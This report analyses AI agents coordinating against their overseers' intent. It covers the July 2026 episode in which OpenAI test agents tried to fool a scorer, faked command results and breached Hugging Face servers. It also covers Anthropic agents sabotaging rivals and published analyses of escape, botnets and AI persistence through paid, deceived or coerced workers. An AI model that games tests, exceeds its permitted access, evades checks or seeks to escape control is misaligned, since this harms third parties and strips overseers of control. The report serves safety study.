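Half of the traffic was agents sharing information with one another. Only about 5% was explicit coordination, but it influenced what many of the other agents did. About ten hours after the first post, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget, so it could run for longer. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research.

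The successor became the main organiser. It divided the problem into several lines of work, such as altering the target programs or the records of each run, and assigned them to particular agents. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. The agents it chose often passed on parts of their work. Of 30 agents the researchers sampled at random, nine had received a job that traced back to the successor.

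Some experiments required an agent to risk its own task. To learn how the scorer worked, several agents left small programs that would report to the board during scoring, after the agents had stopped running. The successor had other agents recruit volunteers that had nearly used up their budgets. At least a dozen agents offered advice or files to one of these volunteers, and its report included the beginning of the command that started the scorer. In a different experiment, an agent tried to force its own machine to restart and was not heard from again. Other agents soon warned everyone not to repeat the test.

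The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. An agent could post HOLD to stop others from changing something, or VETO to block a proposal. On 13 July, after one agent admitted that it had mistakenly posted under another's name and triggered an action, some agents began to add cryptographic signatures to their messages. Nineteen agents published the keys needed to check their signatures, and sent 429 signed messages in all. The signatures addressed a weakness of the drones' auction, in which a captured drone could win every task with false bids. But at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

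Much of the coordination was poor. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, received no reply and went ahead. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. Several agents wrongly claimed they could predict when the machines would restart. The group never found a general way to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

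### The attack and its motive

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning it found a way to read data from one of the company's servers, and hundreds of agents stopped their other work to join in. About 700 agents took part in total, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for some hours. They split into groups with separate jobs, and new coordinators took over from the successor, which played only a minor part in the attack.

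At about half past one on 12 July, some 21 hours after that first success, a large share of the agents stopped running at once. The cause is unknown, but the researchers suspect something outside the agents shut them down. All eleven of the most important coordinators were gone by early that morning, and activity fell sharply. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. By then, the agents had run their own commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI. On this report's scale, that is local harm, because it affected firms but did not cut off any region's services.

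The board outlasted the agents that built it. On 19 July, agents in another OpenAI test, running on a different internal model, found material the earlier agents had stored and used it to regain control of an OpenAI system. The models in Menon and colleagues' study similarly picked up a drifting goal from an earlier model's record.

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report also says that they wanted to cheat by finding solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were motivated more by wanting information about the scorer. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 as interested in helping other agents. It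 classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30%.

Nobody checked those classifications closely. The two motives also overlap, because a record of another agent's attempt might contain a solution and also show how the scorer had treated that attempt. But many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so a search for solutions is a weak explanation for what they did. With either motive, the agents were trying to pass a test, and the damage to Hugging Face was a by-product.

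Many agents recorded in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted "task impossible, peers doing it" and carried on. The researchers found one agent that refused to take part and at most six that considered alerting a person, though none of the six did.

### What makes a message part of a joint plan

The averaging sensors in the smart home also reached a common result by exchanging messages, but they had no joint plan. A message is part of a joint plan if the sender chose it to get others to act toward an outcome, and the receivers consider that outcome when deciding how to respond. In one episode on the board, a team had built a replacement for one of the target programs and agreed that only one agent, called B, could change the shared copy. The copy disappeared and B did not answer. Another agent, D, considered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving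 the copy missing. It looked up how the team had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and uploaded its own backup when no one vetoed it. B later returned, thanked D and left the backup in place.

Nobody had written a rule for B's absence, so B's silence affected what D did only because D knew B's role and what the missing copy was for. By contrast, a hub that turns off a lamp when a motion sensor hasn't reported movement for ten minutes is following a rule somebody wrote beforehand.

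The content of a message doesn't always reveal whether it is part of a plan. One agent set up its machine to send regular signals to the board, so that a gap would show when the machine had restarted. Each signal carried no more information than a thermometer reading. They were part of a plan, though, because the agent had designed them to test competing explanations for the restarts, and the other agents wanted the answer so that they could replace their target programs. An investigator who saw only the signals could easily have mistaken them for routine monitoring.

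The drones' bids are an intermediate case. They determine which drone attacks which target, but a programmer wrote the auction and an operator supplied the list of tasks. The agents on the board wrote their own list and invented the procedure for dividing it.

AI agents can also keep coordinating without exchanging messages. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes a simulated market in which AI agents agreed on minimum prices within a few rounds and kept matching one another's prices after the researchers removed their means of communication. The simulation was one of several experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026. Copies of the same model tend to make the same decision when given the same prompt, so blocking communication between them may not be enough to make them act independently.

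### Agents with conflicting jobs

The agents on the board could all gain from the same discovery, but in another of Anthropic's experiments, at most one agent could succeed. The researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and told them to rewrite one shared program, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed, and the researchers let them run for four hours.

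Every model tested came to believe that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage* quotes Anthropic as saying it "consistently saw a multiagent turf war". Agents disabled their rivals' accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rivals' programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Some of this code copied itself, but neither account describes a model copying itself.

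The published figures cover how the conflicts ended, not the share of runs that included sabotage. Mythos 5 negotiated a truce in 98% of its runs, while the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 more often ended the conflict by force or failed to end it. Mythos 5's truces may still have followed sabotage, because SecurityWeek reports that the most advanced models often locked their rivals out before making a truce. In the runs that ended well, the agents recognised that their instructions conflicted, stopped interfering and documented what they had done. Some asked for a person to step in.

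Disguising code as another agent's work is the clearest evidence of strategic reasoning in any of the cases so far, because it makes sense only for an agent that predicts how a rival will look for the culprit. But the agents were wrong from the start about their opponents, who were doing their own jobs and weren't trying to obstruct anyone. Such errors can be dangerous, because an agent that mistakes a mix-up for an attack may retaliate.

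The agents on the message board reasoned about opponents too, mainly the imaginary scorer. They also looked for ways around automatic security checks that blocked their next step. Wijk and colleagues found little reasoning about avoiding detection by people, although they can't rule out that their analysis missed some. About 7% of the transcripts contain commands whose results an agent had faked, and all the fakes the researchers found were small tests.

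In the two cases, copies of the same model cooperated when one agent's success could help the others and fought when it prevented the others from succeeding, which suggests that they don't cooperate by default. People can also deliberately set agents up to cooperate. In a separate experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions and a shared forum, and asked them to search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and another agent made the final decision on each. When the agents ran on Mythos Preview, the group found far more flaws than agents that worked separately on assigned sections of code.

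### The dispute over whose goals these were

The AI safety researcher David Krueger, who founded a non-profit that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, compares such a group to bees. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, he says that a colony's members all work for the benefit of the hive and "may even be better viewed as having one single mind".

Some of what happened on the board fits this description. A shared goal of fooling the scorer predicts much of the agents' behaviour better than their individual tasks do, particularly when an agent ended its own run early so that others could learn from it. The group also nearly meets Miehling and colleagues' three conditions for functional agency. It acted toward an objective, its members represented how their actions would affect that objective, and it changed course when experiments failed.

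However, the agents were less like a single mind than like a large team of people who mostly want the same thing but each have some interests of their own. One agent promised to sacrifice its run, then tried to put it off for two hours until another pressed it to keep its word. The agent that first suggested leaving reporting programs behind deleted its own minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too great. The agents also overwrote one another's work and eventually needed signatures to tell who was giving orders.

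Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* that the agents had not gone rogue. He says they "did exactly what they were trained to do" and communicated because training had rewarded it. OpenAI's findings support his explanation of why they communicated. The company trains its models to work together through an official tool, but in rare cases during training, agents also used improvised channels, and the training reinforced this. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply over one training run. The training had also rewarded some successful cheating.

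The agents did what they were "trained to do" only in the sense that their training had reinforced the behaviour, not in the sense that OpenAI wanted it. Their instructions were to use only the specified flaw, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Misra's explanation accounts for the behaviour but doesn't make it much less worrying, because developers can't easily tell what else a training run has rewarded.

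His point also strengthens Krueger's analogy. Bees, like ants, evolved to work together, and OpenAI's training also favoured agents that collaborated, though over a far shorter time.

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told Gulf News that the episode was an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue. There is plenty of evidence for his view. Agents had been using improvised message boards at OpenAI since May. On 27 June, staff followed a security alert to a test in which agents were doing so again, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several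 warning signs or failed to act on them.

Negligence explains why the agents had the opportunity to attack and kept it for so long, but not why hundreds of them organised to use it. Guerrero-Saade's view is therefore compatible with much of Krueger's. Krueger himself compares the agents to prisoners whose guards had taken off their handcuffs for a test, which puts part of the blame on the guards. The two disagree mainly about what to expect from a more careful company. If Guerrero-Saade is right, better security would largely solve the problem. Cotra, one of the three investigators, is less reassured. Writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, she calls the incident "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last.

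### Whether it matters that the goal came from people

Sceptics quoted by Gulf News point out that agents described as rogue were working toward goals that people had set. That is true of the final goal, passing ExploitGym, but OpenAI had not set the intermediate goals, such as fooling the scorer or getting into Hugging Face. The agents adopted these as means to the final goal, just as the mopping robot fills its tank to clean the floor.

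Hugging Face had to deal with the same intrusion whether the agents sought its data for their own purposes or for a test score. Checking the agents' instructions for hostile aims would have given defenders little warning, because the instructions were to exploit a program in a test and did not mention Hugging Face.

The origin of a goal matters more for how long the danger lasts, because a goal that comes from a test ends when the test does. The successor dropped the attack when it found no link between Hugging Face and its target program. An agent that sought access to other people's computers for its own sake would not have had that reason to stop. People who set a goal can also usually withdraw it, if they notice what is happening and still control the machines the agents run on.

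OpenAI still controlled those machines. The agents ran in data centres on processors the company supplied, and when many of them stopped on 12 July, the group could not start replacements. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Gulf News that few places in the world could host the smartest current models. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of new technologies, imagines an agent getting around this by renting processors from another company. The agents in July used outside services to reach the internet and store files, but neither investigation describes them moving their own models elsewhere.

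The 1,200 agents also controlled no physical machinery. They reached only servers, files and accounts, whereas an ordinary smart home has devices with motors and heaters.

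## What published analyses say a catastrophe would require

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were the most capable group in any of the cases, but they did only local harm. There is no catastrophe caused by machines to study, so claims about what one would require rest mostly on argument, much of it loose. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) criticises writers on the subject for using "comparatively vague and a priori terms" and for seldom setting out, step by step, how today's systems could become dangerous enough to cause one. Four analyses are specific enough to test, though each concerns a different outcome.

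### Carlsmith on seeking power

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers AI systems with three properties. The first is advanced capability, which means that a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as hacking, engineering, scientific research or persuasion. A weaker system might also try to gain power, but people could stop it.

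The second is agentic planning, which means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans toward objectives. The third is strategic awareness, which means that this model represents fairly accurately what the system could do with power over people and its surroundings. Carlsmith's argument depends on both because he argues that a system could seek power even if nobody gave it that goal. Money, processors and staying switched on help with many goals, so a capable planner may pursue them for the same reason the mopping robot fills its tank.

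A chess program plans well but models only the board, so it can't infer that a faster computer would help it win. A system that modeled computers and money in detail but made no plans could describe a takeover without attempting one.

Carlsmith estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 in six steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
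| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than attractive ones that don't | 40% |
| Some of the systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These probabilities multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The probabilities are his own judgements, and changing both of the 40% figures to 60% would raise the product from about 5% to nearly 12%.

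He counts a permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe even if nobody dies. He doesn't list motors, stolen processors or the ability to do repairs as separate requirements. A system with advanced capability could presumably obtain them by hacking, paying or persuading, but he leaves open how hard that would be.

### RAND on extinction

In May 2025, RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The three-person team started from the physical means of killing everyone and asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team set out to disprove its own hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

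The first scenario was nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three ways an AI might start one. A government could give the AI a part in launch decisions, the AI could deceive commanders with false messages or sensor data, or it could break into the systems that control the weapons. But the RAND team concluded that even detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors, because people live too far apart, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

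The second scenario was a pandemic. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 people out of 8.2 billion, a disease would have to kill all but one in two million. A combination of pathogens might come close to that, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would then have to reach them. The team could not rule out a pandemic as a means of extinction.

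In the third scenario, an AI secretly arranges the manufacture of greenhouse gases far stronger than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, would make the planet uninhabitable. RAND considered the gases a true extinction threat, but The Sociable reports that the team found it unclear how AI would help bring this about.

The team derived four requirements from these scenarios. An AI would need the objective of causing extinction. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating without people, because killing the survivors would take further action after society had collapsed. Vermeer says an AI lacking any of the four would fail.

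That conclusion is plausible for extinction, but it doesn't apply to lesser catastrophes. An AI that started a nuclear war that killed a billion people would not need to keep running afterwards, or even to have a goal. In 1979, American warning computers, which were simple devices, displayed a large Soviet missile attack because somebody had loaded a training tape into them. They nearly misled the officers, who checked other sensors and found no sign of an attack.

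The first requirement is also open to question. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, and it is hard to see how anyone could secretly make hundreds of megatons of gas without meaning to. But the damage to Hugging Face was a by-product of agents trying to pass a test. An AI that ran much of the world's industry might do far greater damage while pursuing some other aim. RAND's three scenarios do not cover this possibility, which assumes people have already handed over control of a great deal of machinery.

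### The International AI Safety Report on loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is a research review by more than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by over 30 countries. It defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. For that to happen, systems would have to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and block countermeasures. The 2025 edition had a longer list of relevant abilities, including deception, persuasion, hacking, AI development and self-replication.

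Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also reported that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a good result is weaker evidence that it is safe.

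This is the broadest evidence behind the four analyses because it draws on many laboratory studies, but parts of it are out of date because it came out before Palisade's replication tests, the July attack and METR's latest results on long tasks. These show clear progress on long plans and copying, but less on resisting countermeasures. Palisade's targets had no defenders trying to remove the copies, and when many of the July agents stopped running, the group could not replace them. The judgement that AI systems can't yet prevent people from regaining control therefore still fits the public evidence, though by a smaller margin than in February.

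Loss of control in this sense would be a catastrophe if it were permanent and broad. A single system that nobody could switch off might do much less harm, depending on what it could reach.

### A botnet that takes over the internet

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within 6 to 12 months (by about March to September 2027), a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

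Amodei bases the forecast on the Hugging Face attack and on the increasing speed of AI progress, which he attributes mainly to AI's growing role in building new AI. He distinguishes the July agents' abilities from how far they departed from what their developers wanted. He argues that a more capable swarm with the same disregard for its instructions could have done catastrophic damage. The forecast is about what such a swarm could do if nobody prevented it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says the size of the risk depends on choices by developers and governments, and he rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster.

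A botnet like this would cause large-scale disruption. NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers released in 2017, did about $10 billion in damage by a White House estimate, so even $200 billion in damage would equal 20 such attacks. The disruption would become a catastrophe only if it killed people on a large scale, for example by stopping water and power for weeks, or if nobody could ever remove the botnet.

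#### Whether "the entire internet" is possible

Security experts immediately objected to the idea that AI agents could take over the internet. Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify considers a complete takeover nearly impossible and very expensive, because the internet is made up of so many different networks and technologies. She would rather ask what "take over" means in practice. Greg Notch of the security firm Expel calls the idea far-fetched and objects to forecasts that skip the steps between concept and reality.

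They are probably right about the literal claim. Even in 1988, when the internet was tiny and had few defences, the Morris worm reached only about a tenth of the computers on it. But an attacker can do enormous damage with much less than the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. A faulty update from one security company gave some idea of the effect in 2024, when it grounded flights, disrupted hospitals and knocked out some banks and news outlets, according to Gulf News. NotPetya also spread at first through updates to a single Ukrainian accounting program.

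The experts who are worried work for companies that sell protection, which is a reason for some caution about their view. But Notch and Dhamani also work for such companies, and would have little to gain from playing down the threat.

According to Gulf News, large companies can respond quickly, but schools, hospitals and water utilities may take years to patch their software. A botnet could lose most of its machines within weeks but survive for a long time in organisations like these.

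#### Whether the computing is a leash

Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, argues that an ordinary botnet costs its operator little to run, whereas a swarm of AI agents needs models and processors. The provider of a commercial model can cut the agents off, and with an open-weight model somebody has to pay for the computing. Lee told Sabin that this dependence is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

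A swarm of 10,000 agents, each keeping one data-centre processor busy at a rent of $2 an hour, would cost $480,000 a day, or about $175 million a year. Most criminal groups could not afford that for long, but a government could. The yearly cost would be less than a thousandth of the damage if the damage reached $200 billion. Stolen processors would be free, but their owners could notice and switch them off. Hijacked gadgets would not help much, because even millions of them provide little computing power.

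The weak point in Lee's argument is that a botnet can persist without agents running all the time. Agents could use expensive processors for a few weeks to find weaknesses and write malware, then leave small, ordinary programs on the machines they had hijacked. Those programs would keep running after the agents had stopped, although, like Kimwolf's, they could not find new ways in by themselves. Cutting off the agents' access to processors would therefore stop the swarm from adapting but leave the hijacked machines infected.

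John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist, doubts that such models could find anywhere to run. He told Gulf News that he would worry more if there were even theoretical evidence that they could replicate on other systems. Palisade had already reported such replication in May, though with fairly small models. Thickstun's doubt about finding somewhere to run still applies to the largest models, which are the most likely to be able to plan an attack on this scale.

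Sabin adds that the July agents were in a hacking test with their safety filters switched off, which is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from a public chatbot. It is less reassuring about accidents inside AI companies, which will keep running such tests, or about open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards.

### What the analyses have in common

The table compares the requirements. "Implied" means that the analysis doesn't state the requirement but would make little sense without it.

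| Capability | Carlsmith | RAND | International AI Safety Report | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent goal | Implied | Required: extinction | Implied | Implied |
| Planning | Required | Implied | Required | Implied |
| Strategic reasoning | Required | Required, to persuade and hide | Required, to evade oversight | Implied |
| Coordination | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Required: a swarm |
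| Actuator control | Not listed | Required | Not listed | Not needed |
| Host compute | Implied | Implied | Implied | Required; source not specified |
| Self-maintenance | Not listed | Required, without people | Partly, to resist countermeasures | Required: a "persistent" botnet |

In all four analyses, a catastrophe would require a system that keeps a goal, plans, and reasons about how people will respond. They differ most on whether the AI must also control physical systems and survive without people, and only RAND lists these as requirements. A botnet can persist in a weaker sense, because power companies and the owners of the infected machines keep the hardware running.

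### Running without people

RAND's pathogen scenario shows why survival would be hard for an AI. It might use drones to spray a virus over cities, but The Sociable quotes the RAND team as saying that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". Parts of that infrastructure would fail at very different speeds.

#### Power

Electricity would probably fail first. Coal and gas plants need a continuous supply of fuel from mines, wells and railways that people run. A nuclear reactor can go 18 months or more between refuellings, but most reactors shut down if they lose their connection to the grid, and the grid would become unstable as plants shut down. Data centres have backup diesel generators, often with enough fuel for a day or two. Dams and solar farms need no fuel and could keep running much longer, until something broke and nobody was there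 to repair it.

#### Spare parts and repair

The processors would last for years. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that a training run on 16,384 H100 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Faults in the chips or their memory caused 220 of those stops. If each of these faults had destroyed a chip, about 9% of the chips would fail each year, and half would still work after seven years. Many of the faults were probably temporary, so the real loss rate should be lower. But cooling pumps, fans and power supplies also fail, and one broken pump can stop a whole row of working chips. Technicians usually replace such parts within hours.

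#### New chips

Replacing the chips themselves would be much harder. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps over several months. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and each machine has around 100,000 parts, many from specialised suppliers. Robots already carry silicon wafers around chip factories, but people install and repair the equipment. An AI without people would need robots to do that work, produce the materials, and repair and replace other robots.

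#### A smaller system

An AI that only had to survive would need far less. One server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1,100 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold GLM-5.2 at one byte per parameter. The server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, or 240 kilowatt-hours a day, which 120 solar panels producing 2 kilowatt-hours each per day could supply, with batteries for the night. With spare servers in storage and something able to swap them in, the system might run for a decade or more.

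RAND's requirement combines survival with the ability to keep acting in the world. Acting needs far more equipment than surviving does. A server in a field, for example, can't search for people hiding on remote islands. The Sociable reports that RAND thought an AI would need either human help or "generally capable robotics" for physical capabilities.

An AI that understood this dependence would have a reason to wait until such robots existed. People are already developing them for factories and warehouses, so the AI might not have to start that industry itself. But it would have to keep its goal and hide it for years while developers retrained and replaced models. The experiments on goal drift covered dozens of steps, far too few to show whether any system could do this.

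### Relying on people instead

Few of the people who keep data centres running know what the computers are working on. An AI could therefore try to keep these workers rather than replace them, by paying, deceiving or threatening them.

Payment may be the easiest requirement to meet. A power company supplies anyone who pays the bill. The AI on rented processors that Anthony Aguirre imagines could pay for the service itself, for example by acquiring Bitcoin, or run at the expense of customers who don't know it is there. "They can't unplug you," he told Gulf News. These steps are ordinary transactions, and nobody involved would have to agree to anything unusual.

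OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described a test in which the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve an anti-bot puzzle. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model falsely claimed to have a visual impairment. The test involved only one brief favour, and researchers helped with parts of the task. A plan that depended on many people over several years would be much harder to keep secret. If 1,000 people are helping and each has a 0.1% chance per year of realising what is going on and reporting it, the chance that nobody does so is about 37% in the first year and less than 1% over five years. However, reports don't always lead to action, as OpenAI's response to the warning signs in June showed, and helpers who each see only a routine task would be less likely to suspect anything.

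Coercion requires the AI to control something that people fear losing. Sabin reports that hackers already use AI agents to extort companies, but the hackers choose the victims and collect the money. An AI acting for itself might threaten to publish stolen secrets or cut off a city's water. The second threat depends on control of physical systems, which RAND identifies as a requirement. Threatened workers can also resist. For example, a technician who understands the cooling system can disable a data centre while appearing to repair it.

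RAND's team considered human help, since persuading people is one of their four requirements. They also required survival without people, because helpers who die in a pandemic can no longer maintain anything. Human help therefore doesn't make this requirement unnecessary for extinction, unless the helpers keep working until robots can replace them.

An AI could more plausibly rely on human workers in a lasting loss of human control than in an extinction. Nobody has to die in Carlsmith's scenario, so engineers could go on running power stations and chip factories for generations after people had lost the power to decide how those facilities were used. Dictatorships already depend on millions of workers who could bring them down by stopping together, but each worker who stops alone takes a serious risk and changes very little. An AI in that position would still be vulnerable to a strike or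 a power cut, so it would have to predict what people would do next in order to stop them from organising one.
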